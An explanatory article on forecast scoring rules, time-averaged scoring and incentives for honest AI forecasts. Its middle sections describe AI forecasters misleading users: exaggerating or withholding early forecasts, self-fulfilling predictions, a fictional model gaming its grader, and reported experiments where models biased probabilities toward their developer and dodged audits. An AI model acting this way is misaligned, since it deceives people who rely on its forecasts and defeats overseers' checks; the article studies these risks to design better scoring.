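# Scoring AI forecasts over a question's whole lifetime

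## What a forecast score rewards, and the two choices behind it

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain, forecasting tournaments collect them from volunteers on elections and wars, and developers now train language models to produce them. A forecast score is a number computed from the forecast and the outcome. People use scores to compare forecasters and to give a forecaster, such as a paid expert or a model in training, a reason to report what they really expect. The mathematics behind both uses is well understood for a single forecast. But a forecaster usually makes several forecasts on a question that stays open for months, so someone has to decide which of them the score will cover.

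### One question from opening to resolution

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no questions about the news, such as whether a particular monthly report would show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% year over year. In an invented example, a platform opens a question of the same form to forecasts 100 days before its scheduled close. Those 100 days are the question lifetime. A forecaster reports 20% on the first day and keeps that forecast for 60 days. She raises it to 40% after a jump in oil prices, then 30 days later, with better data, lowers it to 10% for the last 10 days. The statistics agency then publishes a figure of 3.6%, and the platform settles the question as No. This official settling is the question's resolution.

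Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives each question three dates of this kind: an open date, a close date after which nobody can forecast, and a resolution date on which it expects to know the outcome. If the facts stay unclear, or a key assumption of the question fails, Metaculus cancels the question and scores nobody. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecast stays in force until the forecaster updates it. The latest probability is therefore the standing forecast, and it counts even on days when the forecaster does nothing. The forecaster in the example entered only three probabilities but had one on record for all 100 days, and anyone who checked her forecast on day 75 saw 40%.

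### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is (q − o)², where q is the reported probability of Yes and o is the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the answer is No and 0.81 if it is Yes. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question always scores 0.25, which is why *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as the score of an unskilled predictor.

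The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier worried that existing ways of grading weather forecasts tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", so that they announced something other than what they thought would occur. His version adds the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the version here. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts score 0.19 on his scale. Forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

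The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0, for a forecast of 100% on the right answer. It differs from the Brier score most clearly at extreme probabilities. In Metaculus' example, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by about 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens would score minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

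### Why an honest report scores best

A more obvious rule than either formula would make the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the right answer. A forecast of 80% would score 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not. The table compares this naive rule with the other two for a forecaster who believes that the chance of Yes is 30%. The expected scores weight the Yes result by 0.3 and the No result by 0.7.

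| Report | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected naive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| **30%** | 0.49 | 0.09 | **0.21** | **−0.61** | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.95 | 0.42 |

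A forecaster who believes 30% does best by reporting 0% under the naive rule, but by reporting 30% under Brier and log. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than one's true belief, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Brier and log are both strictly proper.

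The size of the loss from a dishonest report takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be what the forecaster believes and q what they report. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so no choice of report can change it. What remains, (q − p)², is the expected penalty for misreporting. It is zero for an honest report and grows with the square of the gap: a lie of 20 percentage points costs 0.04 and a lie of 40 points costs 0.16. (Gneiting and Raftery use Brier's two-outcome version, which doubles this, and swap the letters p and q.)

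For the log score the expected value of reporting q is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Subtract this from what the honest report would earn and the penalty is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution lies from another. The honest forecast, q = p, is the only one that maximizes the expected log score. The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is (p − q)/(q(1 − q)), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score rises until q = p and then falls.

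The two penalties can differ a great deal. In the table, reports of 10% and 50% tie under Brier because both lie 20 points from the belief, but under log the penalty for the 10% report is nearly twice as large (0.15 against 0.08). The difference is greater for rare events. Somebody who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses 0.00008 in expected Brier score and 0.014 in expected log score. Moving the same 0.9 points, from 51% to 50.1%, also loses 0.00008 under Brier but only 0.00016 under log. The Brier score therefore barely penalizes a forecaster of unlikely disasters for reporting a one-in-a-hundred risk as one in a thousand.

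Under a proper scoring rule, the true probability gets the best expected score, but proper rules can rank two wrong forecasts differently. In an example from Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues' *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), the true probability is 70%. A forecast of 79% gets a better expected Brier score than one of 60%, but the 60% forecast gets a better expected log score. The choice of rule can matter in training too. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B five times, each with a different strictly proper rule as the reward and everything else fixed. On 965 held-out questions, the Brier-trained version had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1861 for the untrained model), and the log-trained version had the best log score. But the log-trained version's Brier score was almost as good, at 0.1653, and the main comparison used one training run per rule, so the ranking between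 those two deserves little weight.

All of this assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider a contest in which only the top scorer wins a prize. Say one entrant believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and expects their rival to report 90%. If the entrant honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance, whereas if they report 95%, they win if it does, an 80% chance. The scoring rule is still proper, but the entrant is now trying to beat the rival rather than get the best expected score.

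### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast score combines calibration and sharpness into one number. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) distinguish these two properties in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen, and likewise for every other probability. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts. For yes-or-no events, it is how far the forecasts move from the base rate (the overall frequency of Yes) towards 0 or 1. Gneiting and colleagues say the aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

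A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one question from another. Suppose that 30% of a large set of questions end in Yes. A forecaster who says 30% for all of them has perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster splits the set in half, says 10% for one half and 50% for the other, and is right about both frequencies. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better average score of 0.17, and the whole improvement comes from sharpness.

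Sharp forecasts that are poorly calibrated can score worse than plain base-rate forecasts. If events given 10% actually happen 30% of the time, their average Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for forecasting the base rate. The extra 0.04 is (q − p)² again, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the general split of the average Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the events given that forecast happen. The refinement part is the uncertainty left within each group of equal forecasts. Every proper scoring rule has a similar split. A proper score therefore measures both calibration and sharpness, whereas a forecaster can pass a calibration check alone with forecasts that carry little information.

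### Which reports count, and when the score becomes known

Everything so far concerns one report and one outcome. The inflation question had three reports, and a proper rule does not settle what to do with them. With the answer No, the forecaster's 20%, 40% and 10% have Brier scores of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01. A final-report score takes only the last forecast before the close and gives her 0.01. A spot score takes the forecast that stood at one chosen moment; if the organisers had picked day 75, she would get 0.16. A time-averaged score counts every standing forecast in proportion to how long it stood:

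0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.073.

The same rule and the same history can produce three quite different results. Metaculus normally averages over time, down to the exact timestamp, so a forecast that stands for an hour gets one twenty-fourth the weight of one that stands for a day.

The choice of weights determines on which days misreporting is penalised. If the organisers fix the weights in advance, the expected penalty over the question's lifetime is the weighted average of the daily penalties, each of which is the squared difference (q − p)² between that day's report and belief. A final-report score gives every day but the last a weight of zero. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a proper scoring rule can stop being proper when the weights depend on how long the question turns out to last.

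Even an honest forecaster should expect a worse Brier score early in a question's life, so raw scores from that period need careful interpretation. The p(1 − p) term in the expected score remains even when the forecaster reports honestly, and it tends to shrink as evidence comes in. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models forecast the same events at a series of dates. With access to dated news, their average Brier score fell by about a tenth from the first third of an event's forecasts to the last third.

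Averaging a score over time changes how much early forecasts count, but it doesn't reveal a bad one any sooner. On day 75 of the inflation question, an observer could calculate the forecaster's average Brier score so far only for each possible answer: 0.064 if it turns out to be No and 0.584 if it turns out to be Yes. The observer can't tell from her record which applies, so the effect of her first 60 days of forecasts on her score won't be known until the question resolves.

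That delay may be tolerable on a 100-day question. In their paper on proxy scores, Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a question about whether humanity will have travelled to Mars by 2030, where a forecaster would have to wait until 2030 for payment. They also describe a US presidential election, where questions about all 50 states close on the same day and no result comes in early enough to show whose forecasts on the other states deserve more weight. Developers of AI forecasters can avoid the delay by using events that have already resolved. Ye and colleagues replay such events, show the model only the news available up to each date, and immediately score every forecast against an outcome that they know and the model should not. This works well for training and comparing models, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a user who consults the model about a live question.

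We can evaluate a live forecast in two ways before its question resolves. The first is to compare a forecaster's successive forecasts with each other. Honest, rational probabilities form a martingale, a sequence whose next value is expected to equal its present one, so a forecaster whose revisions drift predictably in one direction is making an error whatever the outcome. The second is to use a proxy score, which replaces the outcome with a stand-in such as a market price or a later forecast. If a market had stood at 25% on day 75, the forecaster's 40% would have had a quadratic proxy score of (0.40 − 0.25)² = 0.0225 that day.

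Either remedy can be combined with any rule for which reports count. Witkowski and colleagues scored each person's average forecast from a question's first week against a stand-in built from the crowd's forecasts, but an organiser could also apply a proxy score to every day of the question's lifetime. A proxy score is available early, but it depends on the stand-in. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the quadratic proxy score is strictly proper exactly when the stand-in equals the true probability on average. If the stand-in is a market price that runs 10 points too high, the report with the best expected score is also 10 points too high.

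## How a forecaster can mislead for months and still score well

A final-report score gives zero weight to every day before the last, so earlier reports don't affect the forecaster's expected score. The score is therefore strictly proper for the last report but only proper for the whole sequence. Reporting honestly throughout gets the best expected score, but so does any other sequence that ends with an honest report.

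Suppose a forecaster believes throughout a 100-day question that the chance of Yes is 30%, but reports 60% for the first 90 days and 30% for the last ten. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a forecaster who always reports 30%.

| Score | History | If Yes | If No | Expected | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-report | Honest | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Final-report | 60%, then 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | **0** |
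| Equal-weight average | Honest | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Equal-weight average | 60%, then 30% | 0.193 | 0.333 | 0.291 | **0.081** |

The expected penalty of 0.081 is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.3)², because the forecaster reports 60% while believing 30% for nine-tenths of the question's lifetime. But the answer is Yes three times in ten, and then the exaggerated forecasts get a better average score than honest ones would. A single question therefore can't show that the forecaster was misleading anyone.

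The misleading forecast harms whoever uses it in the meantime. Say a company would lose $100,000 if the event happened and can insure against it for $40,000. The insurance is worth buying at a 60% chance but not at 30%. A manager who relies on the forecast on any of the first 90 days buys the insurance and pays $10,000 more than the expected loss of $30,000, but this doesn't change the forecaster's final-report score.

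Early forecasts can be poor even if the forecaster doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Research takes time, and a final-report score gives no credit for doing it before the last day. A forecaster who wants to save effort can enter 50% on day 1 and start researching on day 99.

### What an exaggeration costs

Now suppose the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate; perhaps they sell the insurance. Let b be what they gain, measured in units of score, for each unit of reported probability, so that reporting 60% instead of 30% brings in 0.3b. On a day when they believe p and report q, and the score has weight w, the part of their payoff that depends on the report is

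bq − w(q − p)².

Its slope is b − 2w(q − p), which reaches zero at

q = p + b/(2w).

That is the best report, unless it is above 100% or below 0%, in which case the best report is 100% or 0%. In the 100-day example, an equal-weight average gives each day a weight of 0.01. If the forecaster gains 0.006 per unit of reported probability on a given day, the best report that day is 60%. If the gain halves or the weight doubles, the best report falls to 45%. If the weight is zero, any gain makes 100% the best report.

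A proper score therefore penalises misleading reports but does not prevent them. Organisers can increase the penalty by attaching more money or training reward to the score, but some exaggeration remains worthwhile as long as b is above zero. The penalty can also be small on the day that matters most. If the forecaster knows that the manager will decide on day 40, reporting 100% on that day alone worsens their averaged score by 0.01 × 0.7², or about 0.005.

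Under the log score, the derivative from the previous section shows that the best report satisfies q − p = (b/w)q(1 − q), so the distortion shrinks near 0% and 100%. Suppose a forecaster wants to play down a 1% risk, with b equal to −0.02w. Their best report is 0% under the Brier score but 0.98% under the log score. This gives an organiser who worries that forecasters will hide small risks of disaster a good reason to prefer the log score.

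### Withheld information

A forecaster can also mislead by withholding news. Suppose they learn on day 20 that the chance has fallen from 30% to 10%, but keep forecasting 30% until day 90. A final-report score again gives no penalty. An equal-weight average gives a penalty of 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028, because it penalizes any gap between report and belief, including one caused by an outdated forecast. Outsiders will find this harder to spot than the 60% report, since forecasts that leave out information can remain well calibrated.

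Competition can give a forecaster a reason to mislead. Ban (2017), in *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions*, studies experts who take turns revising a public forecast and are each rewarded by how much their revision improves its score. In his simplest case, one expert reports, then a second, then the first again. The second expert treats the first report as evidence, so a false report makes the second forecast wrong, and the first expert can then collect a reward for correcting it. Ban shows that, under the log score on a yes-or-no question, an honest first report is optimal only if one of the experts already knows everything the other knows. Experts are certain to be honest only in their last predictions.

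Ban also proves that the log score makes honesty optimal at every turn in one case, when all the experts' signals follow a joint normal distribution with publicly known variances. This case may fit forecasts of company earnings, but it doesn't cover yes-or-no events. Bluffing also works only if there is a rival to fool, so it matters more for a group of AI forecasters rewarded this way than for one working alone.

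Some evidence suggests that language models hold back information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) put three AI traders at a time into prediction markets, gave each a private signal about a security worth 0 or 1, and let them post public comments and write private notes to themselves. In 99% of the markets, the public comments were, on average, shorter than the private notes and different in content. This is weak evidence of concealment, since public comments would normally be shorter than working notes. Galanis concludes that the agents weren't planning ahead. They revealed more about their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which could suggest that they were waiting until honesty could no longer hurt them, since markets lasted three, six or nine rounds. But they also revealed more in rounds 3 and 6 of nine-round markets, and they didn't open up at their own last turn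 to trade. Most of these markets ran on small and mid-sized models from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents may well be better at timing what they reveal.

### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

The discussion so far assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. The theory of scoring rules usually makes the same assumption, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states it explicitly. But a public forecast of an election, a shortage or a bank run can affect the outcome. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

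Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe the forecaster's influence by a function f. If the forecaster announces q, the chance of the event becomes f(q). A forecast is honest in this setting if it is a fixed point, meaning that f(q) = q, so that the number is still right after people have reacted to it. In their example a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money, with

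f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

This function has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the expected Brier score at each of them and at two other forecasts.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| **100%** | 94.6% | **0.054** |

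A forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the danger and makes the bank much more likely to fail, when the forecaster could have honestly announced 10% and probably left the bank standing. The announcement scores well because the Brier score favours outcomes that are easy to predict, such as a run on a bank in full panic.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this one, in which the only honest forecast isn't the best-scoring one. If f varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at 0% or 100%. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and adds audits to the model as a deterrent.

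There are partial remedies. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules whose best report is as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They prove that this can't work for questions with more than two outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes zero-sum competition between several forecasters. But even a rule that secures a fixed point doesn't determine which one the forecaster reports. In the bank example, 10% and 90% are both honest and have the same expected score, but they have very different consequences for the depositors.

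Final-report scoring can itself give a forecaster a motive to influence an event, even when the outside gain b is zero. Suppose the chance of an event is 30%, and an early public forecast of 90% would raise it to 90%. A forecaster who doesn't interfere and reports honestly at the end expects a Brier score of 0.21. One who publishes the 90% forecast early and then reports honestly at the end expects a better score of 0.09. A time-averaged score doesn't remove this motive, because a 90% forecast that makes the chance 90% is accurate from the day it appears. Averaging penalizes an early forecast only to the extent that it fails to come true.

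*Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, gives an example in which several AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system forecasts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that it would lose too much by slowing down alone, and speeds up, so the forecast comes true.

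### Why an AI forecaster might mislead

A model might mislead because it has a goal outside the forecasting task. For example, it might favour a policy, a company or its own continued use, and skew its forecasts to influence the people who read them. The formula above covers this case if b is the strength of the preference. Arun uses the same form in a footnote, where the model's expected reward includes a bias term proportional to the probability it reports.

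Training can produce a similar result in a model with no such goal if it rewarded only answers that someone could grade soon. The Redwood post illustrates this with a fictional model called Requiem. In August 2032, Requiem's one-week and two-week forecasts are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. Its user asks about a presidential election three months away and gets an answer that looks more polished than the short-range ones, but events soon stop matching it. By October, the user has seen this happen with several long-range questions.

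In the story, Requiem's developers could reward a forecast by its outcome only if the question resolved within about a month. For longer questions, another model graded the answer immediately. Requiem learned to make accurate short-range forecasts and impressive long-range ones. In the formula, the outcome had zero weight for long-range forecasts, and the gain came from pleasing the grader.

A user would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary difficulty, since three-month forecasts should be less accurate than one-week forecasts anyway. The clue in the story is that Requiem's long-range reasoning also contains errors about intermediate events that its short-range record suggests it should have foreseen.

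Requiem is an invented example, but real training does have limited horizons. Turtel and colleagues trained their models on questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days and rewarded one final probability per question. Every reward came from a real outcome, so the models couldn't earn it by flattering a grader. But the training didn't score any forecasts beyond 90 days. A model trained this way may still forecast honestly on a five-year question, but the training doesn't test whether it does.

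The story also shows a limit of time-averaged scores. Arun is concerned with models driven mainly by reward within a short span of calendar time. If such a model receives its averaged score only when the question resolves, in three months or three years, the score does not affect its forecast today. The w in the formula is the weight that the forecaster puts on the score, which may be much less than the organisers intended. Arun's proposal, recursive forecasting, aims to give the reward sooner by grading each forecast against the model's next one.

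Choosing the forecaster with the best score can also reward lucky bets. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a 2025 paper, gives an example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a series of other coins will each have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. A calibrated forecaster gives every coin a 50% chance of heads. Two others bet on the hidden coin, one by always forecasting 67% and the other by always forecasting 33%. Whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of them will probably beat the calibrated forecaster over a long series, even under the log score. A developer who trains many forecasters and keeps the top scorer may therefore select one that bet and got lucky.

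### What experiments have found

No experiment appears to test the whole argument, in which a language model forecasts the same real event repeatedly, gains from a misleading early forecast, and is scored on the outcome. Such experiments are hard to design. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who study people can assume their subjects want more money, but that it is difficult to give a model an incentive it will believe. Several experiments are relevant to parts of the argument.

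The closest example involving probabilities comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). A user says they are thinking of investing in a named AI company and asks for the chance that the AI bubble will pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the number. Some of the difference may not be bias, because a model could take the question to be about the named company's prospects. A second test therefore asked for the chance that any company would reach human-level general AI with language models, and mentioned the named company only as a tag on a quoted tweet. Claude Opus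 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic in this test.

In another of their tests, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and a bet sent money to a good or bad cause depending on which side of a threshold the estimate fell. An unbiased model's estimates would send the money to the good cause half the time. Those from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Claude models often revised their figure step by step until it crossed the threshold, while saying it was their honest estimate. Nobody scored these answers for accuracy, so the results show that a b can exist but not how far a score would restrain it.

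In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a model sees a number s between 0 and 1 and advises a listener who can't see it. The model is told that its payoff is −(a − s − k)², where a is what the listener ends up believing and k is the bias. Multiplying this out gives −(a − s)² + 2k(a − s) − k², which is a quadratic accuracy score plus a gain of 2k for each unit by which a exceeds s, minus a constant. If the listener takes the advice at face value, the best report under the formula p + b/(2w) is s + k. The eight models tested reported almost exactly that. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of s + k, and with no bias the models reported s exactly. Telling them that honesty was important made almost no difference. However, a listener who knows the bias can subtract it, and then the exaggeration gains the model nothing. The models were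 also reporting a number they could see rather than forecasting an uncertain event.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models state how much each part of a prompt influenced an answer, and a verifier with a limited budget tests some of these statements by changing the prompt. When the chance of a test doesn't depend on the report, the expected penalty is the sum of squared errors, each weighted by its chance of being tested. A time-averaged Brier score penalises misreporting in the same way, with days in place of statements. A false statement that the verifier will never test carries no penalty, just as a misleading early forecast carries none under a score that counts only the final report. If the verifier tests mainly what the model calls important, the model can escape testing by calling everything unimportant.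 Five language models overwhelmingly did this when they saw a table of expected payoffs, and switched to the truth when the testing no longer depended on their reports. Without the table they adapted much less. So these models will exploit a gap in the checking if they are shown that it raises their expected payoff, but they can't yet reliably work this out for themselves.

Models can also misreport without any incentive. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) gave small models problems whose correct probability follows from the stated evidence. When a user pressed for a different answer without offering new evidence, a 7-billion-parameter model changed its answer 77% of the time. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that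 the stated probabilities lacked. The gap was small for the strongest models and need not reflect an intent to hide anything.

### Two objections

Few forecasting contests score only the last report. Metaculus normally averages scores over time, and several AI contests use a spot score, which counts only the forecast in place at one moment. But the argument applies to any forecast with zero weight, so forecasters who know that moment in advance can mislead on every other day without penalty. Organisers can prevent this by drawing the moment at random and keeping it secret. Each day's weight is then its chance of being drawn, and the expected penalty is the same as for an average with those weights. Contests are only a small part of how people use forecasts, however. Someone who asks a model about next year's interest rates will usually get an answer that nobody scores.

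Users would notice a forecast that drops from 60% to 30% ten days before the close, but a single late drop is weak evidence of exaggeration because honest forecasts jump too. The forecaster in the inflation example went from 40% to 10% ten days before the close because better data had come in. If a forecaster exaggerates in the same direction on many questions, the drops become predictable, and an observer who keeps the whole history and looks for the pattern can detect it.

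A careful forecaster can also avoid the jump by lowering the forecast three points a day over the last ten days. They would still report an honest 30% at the close, again without hurting their final-report score. Honest forecasts often drift down this way as time runs out on a question about whether something will happen before a deadline. By the time anyone notices, the manager who read 60% on day 20 has already bought the insurance.

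## Averaging the score over time: weights and missing forecasts

A time-averaged score penalises the early 60% forecast that misled the manager. Whoever designs the score must decide how much each day should count and how to treat days when a forecaster had no forecast. A careless choice on either brings back the incentive to wait or to mislead.

### How Metaculus averages

Metaculus switched to time-averaged scores in 2016. Its announcement, *New scoring system*, said the change would reward players for being right for as long as possible and for forecasting early, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It also acknowledged a drawback: a last-minute forecast now had very little effect. Metaculus considered taking a fraction of the score from the final forecast and the rest from the average. Such a mixture is still strictly proper, since it only adds weight to the last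 day, but it reduces the penalty for exaggerating early. If a fifth of the score came from the final forecast, the penalty in the 100-day example would fall from 0.081 to 0.065.

The present rule is a plain average. Metaculus illustrates it with its Baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 to a forecast of 50% and 100 to certainty in the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. In the example, a question stays open for five days and resolves as Yes.

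| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New forecast | none | 40% | 70% | none | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | **+27** |

On day 4 the forecaster entered nothing, so the 70% from the day before still counted. On day 1 there was no earlier forecast to carry forward, so Metaculus gave 0. The late start turned out to be lucky, because a forecast of 40% on day 1 would have lowered the average to +20. But someone who believes the probability is 40% expects a Baseline score of about +3 from forecasting it, compared with 0 for not forecasting.

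By scoring a missing forecast as 0 under the Baseline score, Metaculus treats the forecaster as ignorant. A missing forecast also gets 0 under its other main score, the Peer score. That score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the question, so 0 is the score of an average participant.

Tournaments therefore need another way to get people to start early. In its older tournaments, Metaculus gave forecasters a score of 0 for the days before their first forecast, as if they had entered the crowd's median, and separately measured their coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which they had a forecast standing. A forecaster's claim on the prize money was the exponential of their total score multiplied by their coverage. Metaculus often hides the crowd's forecast at the start of a question so that nobody can copy it, and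 it sometimes let this hidden period count for half or all of the coverage. However, a thoughtless 50% entered on the first day earns as much coverage as a researched forecast.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed Peer scores, and forecasters with a negative sum get nothing. Someone who earns 200 points by forecasting from the start gets four times the prize of an equally good forecaster who joins every question halfway and earns 100. Squaring also slightly rewards risk, because the expected square of a score is the square of its mean plus its variance. With n similar, independent questions, the squared mean grows like n² and the variance only like n, so the variance matters less as n grows, and Metaculus can call the method essentially proper for a tournament with enough questions.

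### The daily Brier score of the Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament between university-based teams. The Good Judgment Project won it with thousands of volunteers. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project scored them. It computed a Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, for each volunteer's standing forecast on each day a question was open, then averaged the daily scores. The median question lasted 82 days. For days before a volunteer's first forecast, the project filled in the mean score of the active forecasters in the same experimental group. Volunteers who never forecast on a question got that mean for its whole duration. The top 2% of forecasters in a season became "superforecasters" in the next.

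Results from the same project show how much easier forecasting becomes as a question nears its end. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared forecasts from the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week of questions that stayed open for at least a month. In the second year, untrained volunteers working alone averaged scores of 0.46, 0.39 and 0.26 in these periods, and superforecasters averaged 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07. An untrained volunteer in the last week was about as accurate as a superforecaster in the first, so if people can choose when to start, a late start can easily be mistaken for skill.

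### Which ways of filling empty days reward waiting

An organiser can skip the days before a forecaster's first forecast, or fill them with either the group's score or the score of a forecaster who gives every answer the same probability. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 published studies of forecasting skill, 19 of which skipped those days.

The effect of each choice can be shown with a hypothetical yes-or-no question that has three stages of equal length, using scores from Mellers and colleagues. A weak forecaster scores 0.46, 0.39 and 0.26 in the three stages, like the untrained individuals, and a strong one scores 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07, like the superforecasters. The group scores 0.38, 0.32 and 0.16, like the untrained teams. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50%, which represents ignorance, scores 0.5. The table gives each forecaster's average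 if they start at once and if they wait for the last stage, with bold marking where waiting improves the score.

| Forecaster | Starts in | Skip empty days | Fill with the group's score | Fill with ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Stage 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Weak | Stage 3 | **0.26** | **0.32** | 0.42 |
| Strong | Stage 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Strong | Stage 3 | **0.07** | 0.26 | 0.36 |

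Everyone gains by waiting if the organiser skips days without a forecast, but if the organiser fills those days with the group's score, only forecasters who expect to do worse than the group gain. A platform for disease forecasts used a version of this second rule with the group's median. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (2021) explains the intended effect, which is to give a participant a reason to start as soon as she thinks she can beat most of the others. People who never reach that point may stay silent. Their silence could even help someone who uses the crowd's average, but the rule makes weak forecasters look average and gives them no reason to share what they know.

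Participants who can see the crowd's forecast do better by copying it than by staying silent. The average of several forecasts has a Brier score equal to the average of their scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 40% and 60%, and the answer is No. On the scale from 0 to 1, they score 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36. Someone who copies their average forecast of 40% scores 0.16, while someone who stays silent gets their mean score of 0.187. The same effect gives Metaculus' crowd forecast a positive Peer score and explains why the platform hides that forecast early on.

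When the organiser fills missing days with a forecast of 50%, an honest forecaster never improves their expected score by waiting. Each filled day scores 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 2, while someone who believes p and reports it expects 2p(1 − p), which is lower unless p is 50%. On the 0-to-1 scale of the 100-day example, a forecaster who believes 30% and stays silent for 90 days has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036. For one who believes 2%, the expected penalty is 0.207. If the organiser skips empty days, neither forecaster is penalised.

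The disadvantage is that a forecaster can easily beat the score for silence without knowing anything about the individual questions. If one answer in ten is Yes, always entering 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, against 0.25 for silence. This doesn't weaken the incentive to start early, but an organiser who wants to measure skill should also compare forecasters with the base rate.

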